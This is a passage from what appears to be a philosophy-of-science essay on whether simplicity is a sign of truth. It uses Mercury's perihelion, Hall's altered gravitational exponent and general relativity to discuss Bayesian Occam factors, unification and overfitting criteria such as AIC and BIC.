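A preference for simple laws could still have given astronomers a reason to recheck the calculation. Euler gave similar advice in an essay, quoted by Smith, for the Paris Academy's 1752 competition. If future calculations disagreed with observation, he wrote, astronomers could always suspect a mistake in the calculations before they suspected Newton's law. But he based this advice on Clairaut's success with the Moon, not on the law's simplicity.

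### Hall's exponent for Mercury

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced that Mercury's perihelion was advancing faster than the pull of the other planets could explain. Simon Newcomb later put the total advance at about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The known planets accounted for about 532 of these, which left 43 unexplained.

Some astronomers hoped to repeat the success with Neptune and looked for another planet, which they called Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Several people reported seeing one, but other astronomers could not confirm the sightings. In June 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*, proposed changing the exponent in Newton's law instead.

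We can reproduce his result with Newton's formula. Mercury goes around the Sun every 88 days, which makes about 415 orbits a century:

advance per orbit = 43 ÷ 415 ≈ 0.104 arcseconds ≈ 0.000000502 radians

δ = 0.000000502 ÷ π ≈ 0.00000016

An exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 in the law of gravity would explain Mercury's extra motion without a new planet. Hall also showed that this change would not affect the tilt of Mercury's orbit, and would alter the planet's timing so little that it might still fit the observations.

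In *Reasoning from Phenomena*, the philosopher of physics Jon Dorling (1991) describes how physicists react when they derive a theory from observations. They become more confident in both the theory and the assumptions behind it if the theory is unexpectedly simple, but begin to doubt the assumptions if it is surprisingly complicated. In Hall's case, one assumption was that astronomers had already allowed for everything else that affected Mercury's motion.

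Dorling's account fits Swinburne's view of how scientists judge theories, but astronomers did not simply dismiss Hall's odd number. Newcomb used almost the same exponent, 2.0000001612, to correct his official tables of the inner planets, and according to Smith he thought the correction might well have a physical basis. He had some reason to think so. An altered exponent moves every planet's perihelion by the same angle per orbit, so choosing δ to fit Mercury also fixes the predicted shifts for the other planets. Smith's figures below are in arcseconds per century. The second column shows what Newton's law had left unexplained by 1895, and the last shows more recent values.

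| Planet | Unexplained in 1895 | Newcomb's exponent | General relativity | More recent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.4 ± 2.1 | 43.37 | 42.98 | 43.1 |
| Venus | 10.6 ± 36.5 | 16.98 | 8.61 | 8.65 |
| Earth | 6.9 ± 7.8 | 10.45 | 3.84 | 3.85 |
| Mars | 9.0 ± 3.8 | 5.55 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

In 1895 the altered exponent's predictions fell within the uncertainty for all four planets. General relativity would have fit the figure for Mars less well, but that figure turned out to be much too high. More recent values closely match general relativity's predictions for all four planets, and they are far from the altered exponent's predictions for every planet except Mercury.

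The Moon's motion provided evidence against Hall's exponent much sooner. The Moon goes around the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, so an exponent of 2.00000016 would make its apogee advance by about 140 extra arcseconds a century. By 1903 Ernest Brown, who was working on a far more accurate theory of the Moon's motion, could announce that there was no room for a change nearly that large. Hall's law had been a live possibility until observation ruled it out, and simplicity played little part in its rejection.

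### Newton against Einstein

In November 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity gives Mercury an extra advance of 43 arcseconds a century. His formula for the advance per orbit, in radians, is:

24π³*a*² ÷ (*T*²*c*²(1 − *e*²))

Here *a* is half the orbit's longest diameter, *T* the planet's period, *c* the speed of light and *e* the eccentricity of the orbit. Astronomers and physicists had already measured all of these for other purposes. For Mercury the formula gives 0.000000502 radians, the same advance Hall had needed. Einstein could not adjust an exponent if the answer came out wrong. When an earlier version of his theory gave only 18 arcseconds, he needed a different theory, in which space curves near the Sun, to get the rest.

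Grünbaum compares Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity to argue that simplicity is not a sign of truth. To find a planet's path from Newton's law, we solve ordinary differential equations, which describe how its position changes over time. Einstein's equations describe how the geometry of space and time varies from place to place, and they are non-linear, so adding two solutions does not generally give a third. Grünbaum calls Newton's equations "clearly far simpler", yet Einstein's theory is more likely to be true.

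The argument has the same weakness as his example about Thales, because Newton's theory and general relativity did not fit the data equally well. The outcome is therefore consistent with both Swinburne's view and the need criterion. Swinburne can say that Newton's theory was simpler, but that this advantage was outweighed by the evidence from Mercury and later by measurements of starlight bending around the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. A defender of the need criterion can say that the harder mathematics of general relativity produced better predictions.

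Einstein's theory is also not obviously more complex overall. Newton's theory does not explain why the same mass determines both gravity's pull on a body and the body's resistance to acceleration. In general relativity, falling bodies follow the straightest available paths through curved space-time, whatever their mass. Dorling adds that if space-time were flat, a theory of gravity would need one axiom for its flatness and another for how matter makes bodies depart from straight paths. Einstein replaced both with a single axiom about how matter curves space-time.

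King suggests Swinburne might argue that even if observations prompted Einstein to unify gravity and geometry, the overall simplicity of the result could show that a priori standards also guided him. Grünbaum doubts that we can compare the two theories' overall simplicity. In a passage King quotes, Grünbaum calls them "poor specimens for overall comparative ratings of simplicity".

Dorling is more confident because he follows Solomonoff in measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program. But he does not write either theory as a program and count its length. He also says that a theory's length depends on what a person already knows. On his account, a mathematician who works on curved geometry can add general relativity to what she knows with a shorter program than an experimental physicist would need, and should therefore give the theory a higher prior probability. This does not help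 Swinburne much, because he wants simplicity to belong to the theory itself, though it may be a sensible account of how people should revise their opinions.

Gunnar Nordström's theory of gravity shows how hard it can be to judge which of two theories is simpler, even when both use curved space-time. Dorling notes that its field equation looked much simpler than Einstein's. Einstein replied that his own theory was simpler if physicists started from a Lagrangian, a single expression from which the equations follow, and that only his theory gave the same account of gravity for light and matter. People could reasonably disagree about which theory was simpler, but they did not have to settle the question, because Nordström's theory wrongly predicts that the Sun's gravity does not bend light.

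Dorling thinks that each successful theory of gravity was eventually replaced by one that nobody had thought of before and that was simpler still, taking physics as a whole. He concludes that we can say which of the known theories is most probable, but not that it is probably true. Swinburne's comparative thesis is consistent with this, but his example from gravity illustrates the problem. Newton's exponent of 2 may be more probable than 2.00000000001, yet neither law is exactly right. The shift in Mercury's perihelion predicted by general relativity is about 16,000 times the shift that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000000001 would produce.

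### Why three-dimensional space favors 2

Suppose lines of gravity spread out evenly from the Sun in every direction, and the force at any point is proportional to how closely the lines are packed there. If no lines begin or end in empty space, the same number passes through every sphere centred on the Sun. A sphere of radius *r* has an area of 4πr², so at twice the distance the lines are spread over four times the area and the force is a quarter as strong.

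In a world with two dimensions, the lines would spread over a circle, whose circumference is 2π*r*, and the force would fall as 1/*r*. In four dimensions it would fall as 1/*r*³. The exponent is one less than the number of dimensions, so in our three-dimensional world it is 2.

Dorling says that Newton's successors in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries adopted a theory of this kind. It made the same predictions as Newton's own theory, but physicists no longer had to take the exponent from astronomical data. Under Newton's theory, they could respond to an anomaly by proposing a slightly different exponent or an extra term like Clairaut's. Someone who accepted the geometric theory could not take either suggestion very seriously, and had to look for another cause.

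The geometric account gives critics of Swinburne a reason for preferring the exponent 2 that doesn't depend on 2 being a small whole number. If the exponent were 2.00000000001, about two in every hundred billion lines of force would have to disappear each time the distance grew tenfold. No observation requires this loss, so a defender of the need criterion can treat it as complexity the theory does not need.

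Newton found another way in which an exponent of 2 is special. A planet consists of many particles at different distances from whatever it attracts, so he doubted that its gravity could follow the inverse-square law exactly. He then proved that it would if the particles obeyed that law and the planet were a perfect sphere whose density depended only on distance from its centre. The result does not hold for an exponent slightly different from 2, so if Swinburne's rival law held exactly for particles, it would not hold exactly for planets.

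But having three dimensions does not guarantee an exponent of 2. Light from a lamp follows the inverse square in clear air but fades faster in fog, which absorbs some of it. The force between protons and neutrons in an atomic nucleus also fades much faster than the inverse square. So the geometric argument also needs the premise that nothing weakens gravity as it spreads out. Measurements support this premise only to within their own accuracy. To say that it holds exactly, we must either go beyond the measurements on grounds such as simplicity or derive the premise from some other theory, and then we would need grounds for thinking that theory exact.

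### How much room measurements leave

According to Smith, radar measurements show that Newton's theory leaves 43.1 arcseconds a century of Mercury's advance unexplained, with an uncertainty of 0.1. General relativity predicts 42.98. Any further departure from an exponent of 2 could therefore add a few tenths of an arcsecond at most. By the calculation that gave Hall's exponent, that departure can be no larger than about 0.000000001.

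Swinburne's exponent, 2.00000000001, differs from 2 by only a hundredth of that. It would add less than 0.003 arcseconds a century to Mercury's advance, so the two laws fit the measurements almost equally well. On these figures, the law Swinburne prefers fits slightly worse, because the measured advance is slightly above the prediction of general relativity and an exponent of 2.00000000001 would bring the prediction closer. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, this shifts the odds by about 3% in favor of 2.00000000001. Nobody would change their mind about gravity for this reason, which suggests that people do start with a strong preference for 2, whatever its source.

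Laboratory experiments can test the law at much shorter distances, where the geometric account gives physicists a reason to look for departures. If space had additional dimensions too small to notice, lines of gravity would spread into them at short range, and the force there would weaken with distance faster than the inverse-square law predicts. In 2020, physicists at the University of Washington reported that the law still held at separations of 52 micrometres, less than the width of a typical human hair.

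### Choosing among the surviving rivals

The extra 0.00000000001 in the exponent of Swinburne's near rival to Newton's law does not help us predict or explain anything, so by the need criterion we have no reason to assert it. But we still cannot assert that the exponent is exactly 2. Under Mill's rule that we should have evidence for our beliefs, we could say only that it is within about a billionth of 2.

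This caution makes very little practical difference. The observable universe is about 10³⁰ times as wide as a millimetre, and over that whole range the laws' predictions of how much gravity weakens would differ by less than one part in a billion. Swinburne's example is therefore a very clear case of people preferring a simpler law, but almost none of our predictions depend on that choice. The explanation of the exponent does depend on it, because the geometric account works for 2 but not for numbers near 2.

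Declining to choose between Newton's law and a rival limits our predictions far more when the rival is a delayed law, which departs from Newton's only after a set date. If we don't say whether the exponent will be 2 or 3 after 2050, we cannot predict where Mars will be in 2051. Swinburne can reject the delayed law because it has two exponents and a date, while Newton's has one exponent. Under the need criterion, we can reject it only if we count the change as an extra part of the law, which raises the difficulty already discussed for general relativity. The geometric account helps a little, because a change in the exponent would mean that lines of gravity began to disappear in 2050 or that space gained a dimension, and either would be a remarkable event with no known cause. But to conclude that neither will happen, we still have to assume that gravity will go on spreading as it has so far.

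Neither view helps much in choosing between Hall's law and general relativity from the planetary figures available in 1915 alone. The odd exponent and curved space-time each accounted for Mercury's 43 arcseconds, so the need criterion does not rank them. Swinburne's facets of simplicity conflict, since Hall's law has easier mathematics but an awkward number, while Einstein's theory has harder mathematics but fewer separate assumptions. A more promising difference is that Hall chose his exponent to fit Mercury's motion. If the unexplained advance had been 20 arcseconds or 60, he could have chosen another exponent to match, but general relativity would still have predicted 43.

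## How probability penalises adjustable numbers and rewards unification

Intuitively, general relativity deserves more credit than Hall's law for matching Mercury's motion, since Einstein had no exponent to adjust. Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion even if the two theories start out equally probable, because their likelihoods differ.

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, illustrate this with a coin. A friend known for pranks tosses it five times and gets five heads. This result is certain if the coin has two heads and has a probability of 1/32 if the coin is fair, so it favors the two-headed hypothesis by 32 to 1. Jefferys and Berger call that hypothesis simpler because it makes the sharper prediction, which is not what people usually mean by "simple".

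### Averaging over the possible values

A theory with an adjustable parameter gives the data a different probability for each value of the parameter. To get a likelihood for the whole theory, we average these probabilities, giving more weight to the values that the theory makes more probable beforehand. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood:

marginal likelihood = sum, over all values, of (probability of the value × probability of the data given that value)

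If the parameter varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2 + δ, and compare two hypotheses:

- *H*₀: δ is exactly 0.
- *H*₁: δ lies somewhere between −0.01 and 0.01, with every value equally probable.

An imaginary experiment measures δ as 0.00005, with a standard error of 0.0001. Its errors follow a bell curve, so about two-thirds of such measurements would fall within 0.0001 of the true value.

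Measurements can take any value in a continuous range, so we compare probability densities, or probabilities per unit of δ. The density for a measurement *z* standard errors from the true value is:

0.3989 × e^(−*z*²/2) ÷ standard error

Under *H*₀, the measurement is half a standard error from the true value, so its probability density is about 3,521. Under *H*₁, the measurement could have fallen almost anywhere in a range 0.02 wide, so its density is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. Dividing 3,521 by 50 gives odds of about 70 to 1 in favor of *H*₀.

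The data favor *H*₀ even though *H*₁ includes values of δ that fit better. The best value, 0.00005, gives the measurement a density of 3,989. But most values in the range fit very badly, so the average density over the range is only 50, about an eightieth of the best. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, calls this reduction the Occam factor. It is roughly the width of the range that still fits after the measurement, divided by the width of the range the theory allowed before it.

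This calculation improves on the need criterion because it measures how much a theory needs an adjustable parameter. If the measurement had been about three standard errors (0.0003) from zero, the two hypotheses would have been roughly equally well supported. A value further from zero would have favored *H*₁. Critics of Swinburne can therefore explain much of scientists' reluctance to add parameters without assuming that simple laws are more probable than complicated ones.

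Swinburne can accept the calculation too. In his terms, *H*₀ has greater scope than *H*₁ because it is more precise, and this lowers its prior probability. The same precision gives *H*₀ a higher marginal likelihood once the prediction succeeds.

### A sharp rival

A third hypothesis is that δ is exactly 0.00005. Its density is 3,989, against 3,521 for *H*₀, so the data favor it by about 1.13 to 1. Although the hypothesis is odd, it avoids the penalty for flexibility because it has no adjustable parameter and therefore no range to average over.

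This hypothesis gives the measurement the same probability whether someone chose the number before or after seeing the measurement. Someone obviously chose it afterwards, which might make us suspect the hypothesis, but if we want to penalise its oddness, we have to give it a lower prior probability.

Swinburne's comparison between the exponents 2 and 2.00000000001 is a case of this kind, so the penalty on adjustable parameters does not explain why people prefer 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. In the second generation, plants with the dominant form of a trait outnumbered plants with the other form by an average of 2.98 to 1 across seven traits, and Mendel proposed that the true ratio was 3 to 1. A ratio of exactly 2.98 would fit slightly better and has no more adjustable parameters. The reason to prefer 3 comes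 from the theory of inheritance, just as the geometric argument for an exponent of 2 comes from the study of gravity. If each parent passes on one of two hereditary factors at random, a quarter of the offspring should receive two copies of the recessive factor.

In the spring example, the rival law's extra term has an adjustable parameter, *k*, but every value of *k* fits the first three readings equally well. Averaging over *k* therefore gives exactly the same marginal likelihood as the plain law 2*n*. An adjustable parameter does not lower a theory's marginal likelihood until someone makes an observation that depends on it. The same is true of a law of gravity whose exponent changes in 2050, even if we leave the new exponent open. Marginal likelihood therefore does not help us choose a prediction for the fourth weight, or for gravity in 2051.

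### The probability of exactly zero

The odds of 70 to 1 compare how well *H*₀ and *H*₁ predicted the measurement. The probability that δ = 0 after the measurement also depends on its probability beforehand. If *H*₀ and *H*₁ start at 50% each, *H*₀ ends at about 98.6%. If *H*₀ starts at 1%, it ends at about 42%. If we treat δ = 0 like any other point in a continuous range, its starting probability is zero and no measurement can raise it.

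An equal split between *H*₀ and *H*₁ favours δ = 0, because it puts half the probability on that single value. Only 1% of the range in *H*₁ lies within one standard error of the measurement, so the values there together start with a probability of 0.5%. Much of the later advantage of δ = 0 over these values therefore comes from the starting probabilities.

An example of MacKay's shows this more clearly. He asks what rule produced the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. On one theory, each number comes from adding a fixed whole number to the last. On the other, each number comes from putting the last one, *x*, into a formula of the form *cx*³ + *dx*² + *e*, where *c*, *d* and *e* are fractions. The second theory includes this rule:

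next number = −*x*³/11 + 9*x*²/11 + 23/11

It yields all four numbers exactly, but it continues with −19.9 and 1,043.8 instead of 15 and 19.

MacKay gives the theories equal prior probabilities. He lets the first number and the added number each be any whole number from −50 to 50, so the probability of the sequence on the first theory is 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001. With similar limits on the fractions, its probability on the second theory is about 0.0000000000025. The sequence favors the first theory by about forty million to one.

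But suppose we compare only two rules, "start at −1 and add 4" and "start at −1 and use the formula above". Each makes the sequence certain, so seeing it doesn't change the odds between them. Those odds were already forty million to one in favor of the first rule, because MacKay divided the second theory's half of the probability among far more possibilities.

Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, objects that the Bayesian defence of Ockham's razor is circular. A theory with more adjustable parameters can be true in more ways. If we start by giving a simple and a complex theory equal probability, each way the complex theory could be true gets a smaller share than each way the simple one could. The calculation then favours the simple theory because our starting probabilities already favoured simple possibilities.

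Kelly is right that probability theory alone does not supply the preference. But this does not make every use of the marginal likelihood circular, because there can be independent reasons for putting extra probability on a particular value. The geometric argument singles out δ = 0 and gives no support to δ = 0.00005. A critic of Swinburne can therefore assign zero a substantial prior probability based on what physicists know about space. Swinburne will ask why that knowledge deserves more trust than some doctored version of it. The marginal likelihood cannot settle that question, because it can be calculated only after someone has assigned the priors.

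Harold Jeffreys hoped to assign prior probabilities to laws by rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one of his proposals gives a law a prior probability of 1/2^*k*, where *k* measures the complexity of the law when written as a differential equation, so each extra unit of complexity halves the probability. Jefferys and Berger quote his admission that he did not know whether anyone would ever state such a rule precisely enough to cover all laws. He thought a complete version would describe a perfect reasoner arriving in the world "with no observational knowledge whatever".

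### Changing the range

The odds of 70 to 1 also depend on letting δ vary between −0.01 and 0.01, and the choice of these limits was arbitrary. Other limits give very different odds for the same measurement:

| Range allowed for δ | Odds in favor of δ = 0 |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 7,041 to 1 |
| −0.01 to 0.01 | 70 to 1 |
| −0.001 to 0.001 | 7 to 1 |
| −0.0001 to 0.0001 | 1.1 to 1 |

For this measurement, no range centred on zero would turn the odds against δ = 0, but the range determines whether the evidence is overwhelming or negligible. For other measurements, the range can determine which hypothesis the evidence favours. If the experiment had measured δ as 0.0004, four standard errors from zero, the data would favour *H*₁ by 37 to 1 with the original range. With a range from −1 to 1, they would favour δ = 0 by 2.7 to 1. Statisticians call extreme cases of this the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox.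 Berger and Sellke (1987) discuss a test of the same kind, which puts a lump of probability on one exact value and spreads the rest in a bell curve around it, and call the choice of the curve's width "particularly troubling".

One reply is that the range should reflect what people already know. Planetary observations rule out an exponent of 1 or 3, so nobody should let δ vary from −1 to 1. But this mostly moves the problem to an earlier stage, because the original range still matters if we count all the evidence. Suppose we start with the wide range and earlier observations narrow it to between −0.01 and 0.01. Those observations favor δ = 0 by about 100 to 1, since only a hundredth of the wide range survived them. Multiplying that by the 70 to 1 from the new measurement gives about 7,000 to 1, as in the first row of the table.

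MacKay accepts the dependence on assumptions because he thinks inference is impossible without them. He adds that the more flexible theory is penalised whatever the details of the priors, and that these details usually matter less in larger problems. More accurate measurements help in the present example. If the standard error were 0.000001 and the result were still half a standard error from zero, the odds would be about 7,000 to 1 with the original range and 700 to 1 with a range a tenth as wide. The range still changes the odds by a factor of ten, but few people would care about the difference. However, someone can still make the penalty as small as they like by proposing a narrow enough range around zero.

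### Mercury's orbit in the 1920s

Jefferys and Berger use Mercury's orbit to show that the choice of range sometimes hardly matters. They imagine an observer in the early 1920s comparing general relativity with a "fudged Newtonian" theory, which is Newton's theory with something adjustable added. This could be an altered exponent in the law of gravity, the mass and orbit of the planet Vulcan, a ring of matter around the Sun or a slight flattening of the Sun.

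Jefferys and Berger take their figure for Mercury's unexplained advance from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity. In 1921 Poor gave it as 41.6 arcseconds a century, with an uncertainty that they convert to a standard error of 2.0. He reported Einstein's prediction as 42.9. The observation was therefore 0.65 standard errors from the prediction, and its probability density under general relativity was about 0.16.

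The fudged theory needs a range of possible advances. Jefferys and Berger use a bell curve centred on zero, because Newton's law had worked so well that small departures from it were more believable than large ones. They set its standard deviation (a measure of width) at 50 arcseconds because, they reason, an effect of 100 arcseconds on Mercury would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. This theory gives Poor's figure a probability density of about 0.0056, so the observation favours Einstein by 28.6 to 1.

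Jefferys and Berger then vary the width of the curve. A narrow curve makes an advance as large as 41.6 very improbable, and a wide one spreads the probability thinly over many other advances. No width brings the odds in favor of Einstein's theory below 27.76 to 1. They also consider every other distribution that is symmetrical about zero and becomes less dense further away. Even the one most favorable to the fudged theory leaves the odds at 15 to 1 in favor of Einstein's.

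This is a good answer to the objection about ranges, but it depends on Poor's figure being about 21 standard errors from zero. Any distribution centred on zero has to spread widely to reach that figure. In the example of the exponent, the measurement is close to zero, so narrowing the range of *H*₁ removes nearly all of the penalty. The answer also depends on the distribution being symmetric about zero. If the adjustable part could only push the perihelion forward, all of the probability would lie on one side of zero. With the same width, the density at 41.6 would double and the odds would fall from 28.6 to 1 to about 14 to 1.

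A rival theory does much better if it has no adjustable number. With Newcomb's exponent fixed, the modified law of gravity predicts an advance of 43.37 arcseconds. On Poor's figures, the data favor general relativity over this law by only about 1.2 to 1. Anyone who rejected the law on the evidence from Mercury alone would have had to rely on its low prior probability, but by then the Moon's motion had given astronomers a better reason to reject it.

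The calculation does not measure how difficult Einstein's equations are. Grünbaum can take this as support for his view that complicated mathematics does not make a theory less likely to be true. But the calculation also weakens his use of the example, because general relativity is the less flexible theory here, and Jefferys and Berger call it simpler for that reason.

### When one phenomenon is informative about another

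So far each theory has had to account for only one measurement. When there are several, it matters whether a theory needs a new adjustable parameter for each one. Suppose astronomers measure δ from the orbits of two planets and get 0.00005 both times, each with a standard error of 0.0001. One theory has a single exponent for both planets, and the other has a separate exponent for each. In both theories, the exponents can vary over the original range.

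The two theories give the first measurement the same probability. But on the theory with a shared exponent, we can then expect the second measurement to be within a few ten-thousandths of the first, while on the other theory it could still be anywhere in the range. The agreement between the measurements therefore favors the shared exponent by about 56 to 1.

Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, distinguishes two senses of unification. A theory can make separate phenomena informative about each other, as the shared exponent does, or it can trace them to a common origin, such as a single cause. The two often go together, but Myrvold argues that only the first adds to the support that the phenomena give the theory.

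In his example, two reports each list the results of ten coin tosses, and the lists are identical. Perhaps someone tossed one fair coin ten times and recorded the results twice, or perhaps two fair coins were each tossed ten times. On both hypotheses, each list by itself has a probability of 1/1,024, so neither list alone favors either hypothesis. But given the first list, the second is certain if there was only one series of tosses, and still has a probability of 1/1,024 if there were two. Together, the lists therefore favor a single series by 1,024 to 1.

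Myrvold shows that we can always divide the support for a hypothesis in this way. For two pieces of evidence, with support measured on a logarithmic scale:

total support = support from the first + support from the second + gain in mutual information

The last term is the amount by which the hypothesis makes the two pieces of evidence more informative about each other. It can be negative. In the coin example it accounts for the whole difference between the hypotheses.

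Here too there is a sharp rival, a third hypothesis that there were two coins and the results happened to match. Given the first list, it also makes the second certain, so the evidence supports it as strongly as it supports the single series. But it is only the part of the two-coin hypothesis in which the lists match. Its prior probability is therefore 1/1,024 of the two-coin hypothesis's, and the evidence only makes the two equally probable. We do not need a preference for simplicity to see why the third hypothesis is improbable. Swinburne's three philosophers with similar handwriting and the same argument are improbable for much the same reason.

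Myrvold finds the same structure in astronomy. In a bare version of the old Earth-centred system, each planet moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels around the Earth. The planets' motions are unconnected to each other or to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system, with the Sun near the centre, each planet's apparent motion provides information about the others', because they all partly reflect the Earth's movement. Ptolemy's followers could match this by adding a rule that ties every planet's motion to the Sun's. But the bare system gives no reason to expect the rule to hold, so adding it lowers the system's prior probability. The physicist Jean Perrin argued for atoms in a similar way. He listed thirteen phenomena that could each be used to calculate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The results should agree if atoms exist,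 but their agreement would be a coincidence if matter were continuous.

### Does a common origin count for more?

Marc Lange thinks Myrvold's account leaves out the support a hypothesis gains by explaining the phenomena. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in separate packets, or quanta, and used this to explain several phenomena. On a rival hypothesis, there are no quanta, but light behaves by sheer coincidence as if there were. The two hypotheses make the phenomena informative about one another to the same degree, yet Lange holds that the phenomena support Einstein's more strongly because it explains them. Myrvold replies that the evidence raises the probability of both hypotheses by the same factor, and that the coincidence hypothesis's low prior probability is enough to explain why we reject it.

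Myrvold doubts that we should have a general rule giving higher priors to hypotheses that posit a common origin. In his example, a patient has two symptoms, which might come from a single disease or from two diseases that each cause one. If both explanations make the symptoms equally probable, the choice depends on how common the diseases are. To add numbers to his example, suppose that one person in 100,000 has the single disease and one in 100 has each of the others. If the two common diseases occur independently, one person in 10,000 has both, so the explanation with two diseases is ten times as probable.

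This is a difficulty for the view that one cause is always more probable than two, but not for Swinburne, who lets background evidence, such as the frequencies of diseases, outweigh simplicity. His claim is about what to believe when there is no background evidence. Myrvold's only general advice for that situation is to give low probability to whatever one considers improbable, which he admits is "utterly empty". He is more informative about Ptolemy, who knew that the planets' motions were linked to the Sun's but thought that what he saw on Earth ruled out the Earth's rotation. Myrvold thinks this belief made it reasonable for Ptolemy to accept an unexplained link rather than a moving Earth.

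Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid argue in *Unification and Surprise* that the discovery of a unified theory can provide further support for it. Scientists facing very different sets of data may have good reason to doubt that any single theory could cover them all. If they then find one, the discovery suggests that the correct theory is probably unified, and if nobody can construct an alternative, it raises the probability of the theory they have found. Their surprise at finding it has to be well founded, because people who know little about a subject are easily surprised. A conspiracy theory also traces many events to one origin, but such theories are usually so easy to invent that another one should surprise nobody.

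On this account, how much a theory gains from being unified depends on how hard it is to construct unified theories in that field. Scientists learn how hard it is largely from experience, by trying and failing. An empiricist can accept this support for unified theories without treating simplicity as an a priori sign of truth.

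## Prediction, overfitting and the number of parameters

Adding an adjustable parameter to a theory never makes its best fit to past data worse, and nearly always makes it slightly better. A parameter that improves the fit does predictive work as the need criterion defines it, because it makes the observations more probable. But measurements contain errors, and a flexible theory can fit the errors along with the underlying pattern. It may then predict new measurements worse than a simpler theory would. Statisticians call this overfitting. It is a problem for the need criterion because part of a theory can count as doing predictive work and still make the theory's predictions worse.

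### How a better fit can predict worse

Suppose the spring stretches 2 centimetres per weight, but our readings for one, two and three weights are slightly off, at 2.1, 3.8 and 6.1 centimetres. The best-fitting law of the form *an* is 2.0*n*, which misses every reading by 0.1 or 0.2 centimetres. The parabola 1.0 + 0.8*n* + 0.3*n*² passes through all three. For a fourth weight, the straight line correctly predicts 8.0 centimetres, while the parabola predicts 9.0. The parabola's error grows to 2.5 centimetres for a fifth weight.

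The straight line was lucky to be exactly right, but simpler families also do better here on average. Imagine fitting each family to three readings, taking three new readings with the same numbers of weights, and repeating this many times. We can measure misfit by adding up the squared errors, in units where the square of the standard error is 1. If the true law is 2*n*, the averages are:

| Family | Adjustable parameters | Misfit to the old readings | Misfit to the new readings |
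|---|---|---|---|
| *an* | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| *an* + *b* | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| *an* + *b* + *cn*² | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Each extra parameter lowers the average misfit to the old readings by 1 and raises the average misfit to the new ones by 1. Judging a family with *k* parameters by its fit to the old readings therefore underestimates its misfit to the new ones by 2*k* on average.

### Akaike's correction

Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 how to correct for this difference in a wide range of cases. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought his result into the debate about simplicity in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). Philosophers had usually held that data cannot show what form a curve should take, so simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory must settle it. Forster and Sober argued that the data can guide the choice if we ask which family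 of curves will predict new data most accurately. John Norton, in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls this "quite a revelation" to philosophers, who had mostly treated simplicity as a matter of insight rather than something a rule could handle.

The rule is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, *L* is the likelihood of the family's best-fitting member (the probability, or probability density, it gives to the data), and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. If the errors follow a bell curve of known width, −2 ln *L* is the misfit to the old readings plus a constant, and adding 2*k* to this misfit gives an estimate of the misfit to new readings.

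Suppose we test two families of force laws against measurements. The first fixes the exponent at 2 and has one adjustable parameter, the strength of the force. The second also lets the exponent vary.

| Family | *k* | ln *L* | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed exponent | 1 | −50.0 | 102.0 |
| Free exponent, slightly better fit | 2 | −49.6 | 103.2 |
| Free exponent, much better fit | 2 | −46.0 | 96.0 |

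An extra parameter is justified only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1, which means making the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. With a log-likelihood of −49.6, the free exponent makes the data only about 1.5 times as probable, so it should be left out. It should be included if the log-likelihood is −46.0, because the data are then about 55 times as probable.

This gives critics of Swinburne a better test of whether a theory needs a parameter. Unlike the marginal likelihood, it doesn't require us to choose a range of possible exponents beforehand. But statisticians have other tests, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which replaces the 2 in AIC's penalty with the natural logarithm of the number of measurements. With 5,000 measurements, the penalty is about 8.5 for each parameter. The free exponent in the last row improves the fit term by 8, which is enough to justify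 including it under AIC but not under BIC.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Forster and Sober's view that AIC and BIC need not conflict, because AIC may be best for predictive accuracy and BIC for finding the family that is probably true. On this view, whether a theory needs a parameter depends on what we want the theory for. Many statisticians think instead that the two criteria do conflict, and hope to resolve the conflict by finding out which works best in the widest range of situations.

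### Accurate predictions from a false law

Even in the spring example, a false family of laws can predict better than one that includes the true law. Suppose that the spring stiffens very slightly as it stretches, so that the true law has the form *an* + *cn*² with a tiny *c*, and that leaving out the second term adds 0.5 to the average misfit. The family *an* then has an average misfit of 4.5 to new readings. The family *an* + *cn*² includes the true law, but its average misfit is 5, because it has two parameters to estimate from three inaccurate readings. If we measured more accurately, the errors would be smaller relative to the second term, and the family that includes the true law would predict better.

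King suspects that Sober's appeal to overfitting is circular, but doesn't explain how. The arithmetic, at least, doesn't depend on the truth being simple. In examples like the spring, the difference is still 2*k* even if the true law is complicated and belongs to none of the families.

AIC depends on other assumptions, including that the new data come from the same source as the old. This amounts to assuming that nature is uniform in the relevant respect, so before we calculate any scores, it already excludes a law of gravity whose exponent changes in 2050.

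AIC also assumes that we have described the measurement errors correctly. This matters when we apply it to the 1895 figures for the four inner planets, treating the stated uncertainties as standard errors. With the exponent fixed at 2, the misfit is about 434. Newcomb's exponent reduces it to 1.1, or 3.1 with the penalty for one parameter. General relativity has no exponent to adjust and scores 4.3. AIC therefore slightly favors the altered exponent over Einstein's theory, although later measurements clearly favor Einstein's. This happens mainly because the 1895 figure for Mars was wrong by about twice its stated uncertainty, which AIC cannot detect.

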